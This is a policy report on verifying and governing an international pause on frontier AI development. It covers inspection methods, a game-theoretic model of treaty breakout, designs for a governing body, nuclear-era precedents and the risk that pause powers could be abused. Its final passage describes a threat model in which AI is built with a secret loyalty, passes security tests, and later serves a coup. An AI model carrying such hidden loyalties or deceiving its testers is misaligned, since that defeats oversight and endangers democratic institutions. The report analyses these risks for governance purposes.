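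Limits on computing power look like one of the best options for a pause that had to begin soon, but they would do little to stop research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these advances with computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips, so a group of 128 chips would be more than enough for such experiments. The limits would still slow researchers down, because some ideas can be shown to work only at larger scale.

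If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, they could ask its owner to switch it off. A shutdown is much easier to verify, and Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat it as the reliable last resort for known sites. However, the country would lose whatever useful work the chips had been doing.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below that.

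Electricity records have the same limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out, but it could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory rather than a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* therefore recommends satellite images as one method among several.

A deliberate cheat would also disguise the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. Both sizes are far above the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips for undeclared clusters. At the speeds assumed in the draft, 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run of 10^24 operations in a little over a day.

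Sales records suggest how many chips might be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They expect further work to trace most of the rest and leave around a million, or 5 percent, unaccounted for. Many may belong to ordinary small companies. But the AI Futures Project assumes only about 1.5 percent of chips would stay hidden under Plan A, so the plan's inspectors would have to do considerably better than public researchers have.

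The seabed would be a difficult place to hide a large data center. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers putting 100,000 H100 chips there. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be very hard. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and many faults in such systems need someone to unplug or clean a part by hand. The builders would also need one of perhaps 20 to 30 ships able to lay the power cable, and commercial ships normally broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues think someone cheating would more likely build underground or in a building that looks like a factory.

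A site is usually easiest to spot during construction, so a country planning to cheat has a reason to build before it signs, when no one has the right to inspect. Inspectors would then have to find a finished building, probably from old satellite images, purchase records or somebody who had worked there.

### People who might talk

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme would give people on such projects regular, private meetings with inspectors. Scher would also offer asylum to whistleblowers' families and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

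Such a programme could start quickly and would reveal few technical secrets if the questions stayed narrow. It would work badly against a small, loyal team under constant watch. Biopreparat is a discouraging precedent, since it had a huge staff and still kept its secret for about 15 years. An AI project may soon need far fewer people, because AI systems are taking over much of the research, though it would still need people to supply the chips and keep the power running.

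Inspectors could also interview employees separately and look for contradictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff. Well-prepared liars might go undetected, and existing lie detectors are unreliable. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better ones because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without a country's permission. They might intercept messages, recruit an insider or follow payments for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries would have to take its word.

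A tip is most useful if inspectors can act on it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in the territory of another member, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. An AI treaty that relied on surprise visits would probably need to make them routine, so that requesting one did not amount to a public accusation.

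The table gives rough estimates of how soon each method could be ready, based mainly on work by Scher and Thiergart and by Baker and colleagues.

| Method | How soon it could work | What the inspected country would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, counts and cameras | Within about a year, given access | Locations and sizes of its data centres |
| Chips that report their location | Two to four years | Approximate location of each chip |
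| Rerunning declared jobs | After both sides build a trusted data centre | Code, data and model weights, inside a sealed site |
| Security features on AI chips | Partly available, but probably breakable by a leading state | Little if the features are secure, possibly model weights if they are not |
| Network taps and power meters | After more research and mass production | Samples of data traffic and patterns of use |
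| Slow connections between groups of chips | Probably soon, with existing technology | Network layout, but no code |
| Satellite images | Now | The outside of buildings |
| Electricity records | Now, if utilities cooperate | Industrial power use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Soon, and both have precedents | Whatever employees disclose |
| National intelligence | Now | Whatever the agencies can discover |

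Current methods can help find hidden sites, but none reliably shows what a known data centre is computing. The quickest ways to check this require giving foreigners access to buildings and staff. Better technology could eventually make inspections less intrusive, but two governments that wanted a pause next year would have to accept human inspectors. Even then, they could not be sure of finding all cheating, so it matters how much time they would have to look for it.

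### The response window

The economist Li Gan models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which defines the response window as the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance. In the main example, the leader's window closes when the follower draws level, so the leader must detect the follower's advance and restart its own programme before then.

Gan calculates the follower's progress with this equation:

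dF_B/dt = a_B · e^(γt) · φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ · (F − F_B)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. A value of 0 means AI that can automate machine learning engineering, and 1 means AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.
- The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a speed set by a_B, grows at a rate γ as the follower gets more compute, and speeds up as its models become better at research (φ).
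- The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction δ of the gap, 10.6 percent in the main example. This term drops to zero once the follower has caught up.

In the example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. It takes longer than six months because 81 percent of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. As the gap closes, the follower has less to copy and must rely on its own slower research. A follower that had been keeping pace without the leader's ideas would close the same gap in six months.

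Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's estimates, then worked out how much copying would make both true. The 81 percent therefore follows from the 12-month estimate, and no one has measured it.

### When only one country pauses

In this scenario, the leader can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it. The next table shows Gan's results for the chance of a global catastrophe while the follower keeps racing. The middle column assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, and the last column assumes it cannot.

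| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both programmes continue |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives safety 25% | 41% | 86% |
| Slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older models | 87% | 97% |

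The high starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a single developer racing at full speed has a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The differences between policies are more informative than the absolute risk levels. A 12-month pause lowers the risk a great deal in the middle column but hardly at all in the last, because a pause by the leader cannot make the follower's AI safe.

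The risk ceiling and the older-models rule can make matters worse. Without a follower, they would reduce the danger from the leader's own AI from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. But both rules slow the leader most when AI is already very capable. The follower then catches up, with systems that are equally dangerous, and by assumption it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. A regulator who measured only domestic companies would think the rules were working. Gan did not test Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement, but it might have the same problem if it took effect late and China kept going.

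A leader could pause for longer by slowing the follower. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. In this scenario, protecting research secrets adds more time than slowing the supply of new chips, although Gan does not estimate how hard either would be. This raises a problem for Plan A, which would publish AI research.

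### When both countries pause

If both countries stop improving their models, the gap between them stays the same. But their compute keeps growing, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating later can therefore do its own research faster and catch up sooner.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed to deter it (expected findings a month) |
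|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 |

A fixed standard for detection would soon be out of date. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to find a breakout within a year, which is just fast enough at the start. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out.

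Gan then asks whether both governments would pay for enough monitoring. In the example, each values a joint pause at 2.5, a race at 1.0, and a breakout its rival fails to answer at 3.2. If a country cheats and is caught in time, it ends up in the race. If inspectors would average m findings a month, they catch a cheat within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw).

Compared with racing, a country gains 2.2 by cheating successfully and 1.5 by cooperating. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile when the level of monitoring, m, is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or about 0.383/w, where w is the number of months the follower needs to catch up. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The two limits are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the follower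 could catch up any faster, deterring it would cost more than the pause was worth.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9, so both governments would choose to cooperate only until then. They could keep monitoring each other after that, but each would rather race than pay for the monitoring.

In this model, a 32 percent chance of catching the follower in time is enough to deter it at the start, but a follower that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A president would probably want better odds. By Gan's formula, cutting the follower's chance of success to 10 percent would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would choose.

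In Gan's example, two changes could make the agreement last longer. If both countries also did the same amount of safety research and verified it, a pause would be safer and worth more to them, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, would extend it to month 31.8. The example stops there because the planned pause lasts 36 months, and a country that started cheating later would not catch up before it ended.

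Small difficulties shorten the agreement just as easily. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, and never begins if monitoring costs twice as much.

An agreement is also harder to reach between countries with similar computing power. A follower six months behind the leader but with equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, even without borrowing any ideas. Deterring it from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so the two countries would not sign unless monitoring became much cheaper. Both the MIRI draft and Plan A would give China access to more chips under supervision, partly to persuade it to join. In Gan's model, the extra chips would leave the United States less time to respond if China cheated.

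### How much to trust the dates

Gan says these dates follow from chosen inputs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. They depend most on how fast compute grows and on the cost of monitoring. If compute doubled every three months, the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. The payoffs are also illustrative, because nobody has measured how much either government values a pause.

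The threat to restart is another weak point. In the main example, Gan assumes governments see less danger than the catastrophe estimates in the earlier table imply. With those higher estimates, an early race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower would know this and have no reason to comply. Safety research would eventually make the threat believable, but the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

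In the model, falling behind also counts as a defeat in itself. In the same scenario, a leader that failed to notice the breakout and waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, at month 39.6. Cheating would therefore do little to change the final result. The danger is that the follower might use a temporary lead to launch a cyberattack or force concessions.

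Gan also assumes that the cheating country can use its normal research programme and all of that programme's compute. This would be much harder if inspectors had counted most of the chips. Suppose a hidden project had only 1 percent of the follower's usual research compute. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the project's own research would run at a tenth of the normal speed. In the simplest version of the model, with constant speeds, catching up would then take about 28 months instead of 12. Counting chips is therefore worthwhile even if some stay hidden, because it leaves more time to find them.

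A country could instead expel the inspectors and use all its chips openly. It would advance much faster, but its rival would know on the first day and could spend the whole window responding.

### A five-year pause

Plan A would pause development from 2035 to 2040, or 60 months. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts less than a third of that time. With matched safety research, it would still end almost three years before the pause does. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could continue past month 31.8, but only until about month 37 by the same equation. By month 60, the follower could catch up in roughly one month, which is hardly enough time to investigate a suspicious site.

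Plan A has a further difficulty because it would keep the two countries level, so a country that cheated would move ahead at once. The outcome then depends on how big a lead the cheater needs before the other side can no longer respond. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, Gan finds that no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months of progress, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

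The most promising remedy is to slow the growth of compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which would multiply it about ninefold by month 18.9 and about a thousandfold in five years. If a treaty kept growth well below ninefold over the full five years, the follower's window would close much more slowly, and the main example's agreement could last the whole term. The MIRI draft's chip controls point in this direction. Plan A expects compute to grow tenfold or even a hundredfold before a deal collapses, so it would need a tighter limit on new data centres or inspectors who could find a secret project faster each year.

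## Who would run an international body, and whom would it answer to?

Inspectors can report a secret data centre, but somebody else has to judge their evidence, order the country responsible to stop and decide what to do if it refuses. Whoever does this would have to act quickly. In Gan's main example, a follower that starts cheating a year into a pause catches up with the leader in less than nine months. The same people would probably also decide when to tighten the limits and when to end the pause.

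Governments could organise an international body in at least five ways. They have not yet agreed to any, so the table relies on draft proposals and on how older organisations of each kind have worked.

| Model | Members | How it would order a pause | Who would pay | What it could inspect | If a great power refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power council | The United States and China, perhaps a few others later | Both agree | Mainly the two governments | Data centres in both countries and in any that join | If either of the two refuses, there is no pause |
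| Club of democracies | The United States and its allies | By consensus, under each member's own law | Each member, for its own enforcement | Members' data centres only | It can go ahead without China but hardly without the United States |
| Inspectorate | Most countries | A treaty sets the limits and a board votes on violations | Members, through dues based on wealth | Declared sites, and others if the treaty allows | The board can refer the case to the UN Security Council |
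| Joint project | Countries that supply money, chips or researchers | Its board stops its own work | Members, perhaps with income from the project's AI | Any large data centre outside the project | The project has a rival and may have to race it |
| UN body | All 193 UN members | Nine of the Security Council's 15 members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it | Members, through UN dues | Whatever the Security Council orders | A permanent member can veto the order |

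### A council of two

The MIRI draft gives most decisions to an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body would coordinate the limits and the inspections. Scher and colleagues would let the council admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, but they want few governments to have a say over changes to the treaty, so that it can adapt quickly.

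In a council of two equal members, each has a veto, because one vote out of two is not a majority. The effect of a deadlock depends on the default. The draft's ban would begin with the treaty, so it would stay unless both countries agreed to lift it.

A deadlock over tightening the limits would be more dangerous. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after two years a run just under the legal limit would produce a model that had once taken nine times as much computing. Either country could block a lower limit by withholding its vote. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the limits on a fixed schedule unless both countries voted to stop.

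Adding members would make the voting rule matter more. Suppose Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea joined because of their importance to chipmaking. Under simple majority rule, these three could outvote the United States and China and order a pause that neither would obey. If a decision instead needed three votes, including those of both superpowers, the United States and China could pass a joint proposal with the support of any one of the newcomers.

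The draft also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance, so neither government would have to rely entirely on the technical body's staff. Most other countries have no comparable intelligence agencies and would have to rely on what the body or another government told them.

### A club of democracies

Amodei's plan would start with democratic countries. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a similar group, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members decided by consensus and enforced the decisions under their own laws, without a treaty or inspectors. Some restricted technology still reached the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold it equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

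An AI club could put more pressure on outsiders, because its members would make most of the world's advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The closest existing group is Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply chain for chips and AI. It has 25 member states, according to *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026) from DENIC, the registry for German internet addresses. Its members include the United Arab Emirates, so it is not strictly a club of democracies, and its purpose is to secure supplies, not to pause AI development. If an AI club copied CoCom's consensus rule, one government with a promising AI company could block a pause for all the members.

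China would probably regard the club as hostile. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Security Council in September against "banding together into a petty us-vs.-them clique". A club might therefore give its members some time but make it harder to reach the agreement with China that they would eventually need.

### An inspectorate

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. A board of 35 countries runs it, normally by majority vote, and no country has a veto. Members pay according to their wealth, and the United States contributes roughly a quarter of the regular budget.

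The board can be slow. An exile group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant in August 2002, but the board didn't find Iran in breach of its obligations until September 2005, and it referred the case to the Security Council the following February. The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than ten months after the referral. Even those ten months might be long enough for a country cheating on an AI pause to win the race to advanced AI. An AI inspectorate would need penalties that took effect without another round of diplomacy.

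The IAEA's access is limited too. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. The agency responded with an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. The five officially recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) observes that this kind of monitoring has applied largely to regional powers. An AI inspectorate, by contrast, would have to start with the United States and China.

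Emery-Xu and his co-authors add that great powers have not submitted to similarly invasive monitoring, which is slightly too strong. Under a 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a plant in Utah for 13 years, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. But each side sent its own people, which is better evidence for a two-power council than for an international agency. AI may also be harder to open to inspection than missiles, because a cyber weapon can become useless once an enemy knows how it works, while a missile still works after an enemy has counted it.

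An inspectorate formally answers to all its members, but the largest contributor can have much more influence than its one vote gives it. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, campaigned to remove its director, José Bustani. He had been trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty while Washington was considering war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions, and a tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Washington or Beijing might similarly try to remove an AI inspector whose findings embarrassed it.

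### The plan of 1946

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the Security Council in September that the international community must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then", though the first attempt to regulate the atom failed.

In March 1946 the American government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, a proposal by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and advisers led by David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. The report rejected a system based only on inspection. Much of the work needed for nuclear power is also needed for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to guess what a country intended.

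The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and run all the dangerous plants itself. Countries could still do safe work, such as medical research. But any country that built its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for, which would give the others a clear warning. The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its own territory.

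President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of this to the UN in June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them. Acheson doubted this would help, since nobody could punish a great power without a war.

The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. Under the Baruch Plan, international control would begin in stages, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Five days after the plan was presented, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out the controls. Under his proposal, the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

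Under the American sequence, the United States would have kept the only bombs while foreigners surveyed Soviet mines and factories. The Soviet sequence would have disarmed the United States before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. Moscow also expected countries friendly to Washington to hold a majority in the new Authority. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

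The plan would probably have failed even with a better draft. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the United States exploded a test bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. But countries could easily have the same argument about the order of steps with AI. China might want access to advanced chips before it admits inspectors, while the United States might want a count of China's chips before it slows its own companies. The MIRI draft's six stages are one way to avoid this, because neither country would have to give up much before seeing what the other did.

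### The bargain that lasted

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required less of the great powers. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. Every other member promised not to build any and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

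Nuclear weapons spread less than many people had feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but by the mid-2020s only nine did. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was only one cause, since American promises of protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never disarmed. The United States and Russia destroyed most of their Cold War warheads but still own nearly nine-tenths of those that remain. India refused to join the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. The main nuclear suppliers still exempted it from their export rules in 2008. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has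 joined it.

A treaty that let today's AI leaders continue while stopping everyone else would repeat this inequality. It also wouldn't pause advanced AI, since the leaders are the ones developing it. The MIRI draft applies the same training limits to the United States and China as to everyone else, but it would still govern unequally, because those two countries would set the limits for the whole world.

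### Would great powers give up something they cannot replace?

Emery-Xu and colleagues think non-proliferation, combined with norms on how states may use a technology, is the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent. Limits on development backed by verification would address more of the risks, but the same researchers find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

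Earlier bans broadly fit this pattern. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, it had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an attack. Treaties that capped the number of missiles left both superpowers with plenty. Advanced AI has no obvious substitute, since it could improve almost all weapons and the economy that pays for them.

These cases are few, though, and may not be similar enough to settle the matter. Governments in the past were deciding whether to give up weapons they expected to control. A government that believed superintelligence would escape its control would have much less to give up. This is another reason leaders' beliefs about the danger matter so much. History suggests they will not stop if they see AI mainly as a weapon, but the nuclear record is a poorer guide if they mainly fear an accident that would kill their own citizens too.

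Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore want governments to reconsider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. They argue that it would need less invasive monitoring than a system of verified limits, though it might erode national sovereignty. The reason is much the same as in 1946, because if only one project may train frontier models, inspectors elsewhere can look for any large training run without working out whether it is legal. Pausing would also be simpler, because the project's board could stop the work without needing several competitors to stop at once.

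The difficulty is choosing the board. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, each member state has one vote and pays according to its national income. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept one vote each among dozens of countries on a technology this valuable. If votes depended on contributions of chips and money, they would dominate, and the joint project's politics would be much like those of a two-power council. An AI monopoly would also have to close or absorb every existing frontier developer, whereas CERN has no power to forbid physics research elsewhere.

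Scher and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an international body would not know how to align advanced AI, because nobody does. A monopoly would remove the pressure to race, but it could still build AI it could not control. It would also concentrate a great deal of power and risk despotism if the wrong people took it over.

A monopoly might also arise without an agreement, if one country's lead kept growing until nobody could compete. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this fourth possibility "perhaps not unlikely". They see no reason to assume that whoever dominates AI would be as restrained as the United States, which did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to rule the world. They conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is most feasible.

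### Countries without frontier AI

Most countries have no frontier developer and little say over the countries that do. Global Issues' *International community to lay foundations for urgently needed AI governance* (2025) cites a 2024 UN report that found 118 countries belonged to none of the significant international initiatives on governing AI, and only seven, all developed, belonged to every one.

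Under the MIRI draft, these countries would have no seat on the council at first. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all of them to join, either because they fear AI or because they want benefits such as security.

The draft has a weak legal basis for enforcing its limits on countries that refuse to join. A treaty normally binds only the countries that accept it, and the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. A country that never signed could reasonably call an attack on its data centre illegal, even if the United States and China had both approved it.

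The Security Council could fix this. In 2004 it ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, whether or not the country had signed the relevant treaties. A similar order on AI would need seven votes besides those of the United States and China. Britain, France and Russia could each veto it, which would give them considerable bargaining power even without a seat on the Executive Council.

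Other countries could bargain too. The Netherlands and Taiwan could make their help with chip controls depend on getting a vote. A country with cheap electricity could threaten to host forbidden data centres, though it would risk sanctions or worse. Poorer countries could jointly refuse inspectors until they got seats on the council. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice whether enforcement against non-members was lawful, as it asked about the legality of nuclear weapons in 1994, but the court's answer would be advisory.

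They would also have reason to ask for benefits in advance. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and other countries. Russia invaded it 20 years later. A government that gave up its chips on the promise of future access to somebody else's AI would take a similar risk.

### What exists in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025, a scientific panel and a global forum, but neither can order a pause. According to PBS's *Watch live day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025), earlier AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France produced only non-binding pledges.

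The panel has 40 members and two chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Like the UN's climate panel, it gives governments evidence and leaves decisions to them. Its first report, published at the start of July, warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, either on its own or when used by malicious people (UNRIC, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*). The panel also acknowledged that policymakers might not have the evidence they need until it is too late to act. Its second report is due in April 2027, and a yearly report would be far too slow to trigger a pause. The panel reacted faster in September, when it warned after the Hugging Face attack that current safeguards were "unravelling" (Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

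The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates discussed common standards and tests, and wanted humans to keep the final decision in areas such as policing, health care and military AI. They meet again in New York in May 2027, where The Stack (2026) expects them to move towards international regulation, though it says the UN would have very limited power to enforce any resulting rules. The US government rejects the dialogue altogether.

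China has founded an organisation of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa, signed its agreement on 16 July. By the end of August it had 38 members, none of them Western. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first founding member to approve it.

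SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as having a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Any state can join. The organisation was still settling its leadership and governance after the signing. Its priorities are to train people and spread AI technology in developing countries, to match suppliers with customers, and to support the UN's work. None of these involves inspecting AI developers or limiting what they may build.

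WAICO could still affect a future pause because it offers poorer countries benefits they want now, while a pause treaty would mainly restrict them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that China plans about 5,000 training opportunities through regional groups such as the African Union. If Beijing agreed to a pause, it could use WAICO to bring in many poorer countries. But China is the only member with developers near the frontier, and SESEC asks whether the others will simply adopt Chinese standards.

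Guterres attended the launch and said that a few countries or companies must not govern AI alone and that every nation needed "a seat at the table". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) ends the quotation there, but DENIC quotes him as adding that "the table has now been built through the Global Dialogue", which is the UN's forum, not China's. WAICO operates outside the UN system, and Guterres evidently did not want it to become a replacement.

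At the Security Council in September, Amodei asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do. He and Altman said that no single company or country should hold all the power of AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency next year and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 is a useful place to negotiate because it includes both the United States and China, but its declarations have no legal force.

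Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same meeting that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure. He instead offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. The Security Council is the only existing body that could legally order every country to pause, and the United States can veto such an order.

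## Could the power to pause be abused?

The United States can block a global pause with its Security Council veto, but the veto can't stop an American president from ordering a pause at home and using it for his own purposes. This would be capture, the use of a pause power by a ruler, agency, company or bloc for its own advantage. Capture can begin in good faith. A government might order a pause because it fears AI, and then it or its successor might find other uses for the inspectors, the idle chips and the emergency law.

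### From a pause to a monopoly

The most obvious abuse is for a government to stop private developers and continue development in secret. The pause would supply much of what the secret project needed by leaving good researchers with little to do and data centres with spare capacity.

Even a small project could pull ahead if everyone else stopped. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, a government laboratory with 4 percent of the research computing that a leading company normally uses would advance at a fifth of that company's normal speed. Without a pause, it would soon be irrelevant. But if it started with the companies' best models, a three-year pause would give it a lead of about seven months of normal progress. With 25 percent of the computing, the lead would be 18 months.

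A government could abuse a pause by exempting companies it likes. Any sensible pause needs some exemptions, such as for medical software, and whoever grants them can ask for something in return. During Trump's first term, companies could apply for exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods. Veljko Fotak and three other economists found that companies that had donated to Republicans were more likely to get exemptions, and companies that had donated to Democrats were less likely to.

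The US government has already made deals of this kind with chip companies. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Export licences exist to protect national security, and a payment does not make a dangerous chip safer. Later that month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, two weeks after Trump called on the company's chief executive to resign. A licence to keep training during a pause could be worth more than either deal, because its holder would have few legal competitors.

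The monitoring system could also be abused to spy on individuals, though how much it would reveal about them depends on the method. A count of the chips in a data centre reveals almost nothing about anyone's politics. A register of AI researchers, which the MIRI draft would make possible, would reveal more. Checking how people use existing models would reveal the most, and Scher and colleagues expected such checks to become necessary once those models could do much of the work of AI research. People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their opinions, and an agency that searched these conversations for forbidden research could also search them for a journalist's sources.

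Governments have misused narrower tools than the power to pause AI. The Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments for use against terrorists and serious criminals, but some governments used it on journalists and opposition politicians.

A government could also abuse the power to pause by prolonging an emergency indefinitely. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. His successors kept renewing it, and it was still in force in 2025, more than 40 years after the hostages came home. An AI emergency would be even easier to prolong, because nobody can prove that the next system would be safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats the ability to judge how risky a new system would be as separate from the ability to restrain its development. A ruler who controlled both could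 keep extending a pause by finding each time that the risk was still too high.

These abuses reinforce one another. A government with a secret laboratory can prolong the emergency to give the laboratory more time, grant exemptions to win support in industry, and use monitoring to learn whether a private competitor is catching up. It could become the only holder of advanced AI.

### A coup without soldiers

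Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, and some commanders refused to have legislators dragged out. The 190 legislators who got into the chamber voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it.

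Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. They identify three risk factors:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
2. People who build AI could give it a secret loyalty. A military robot might pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
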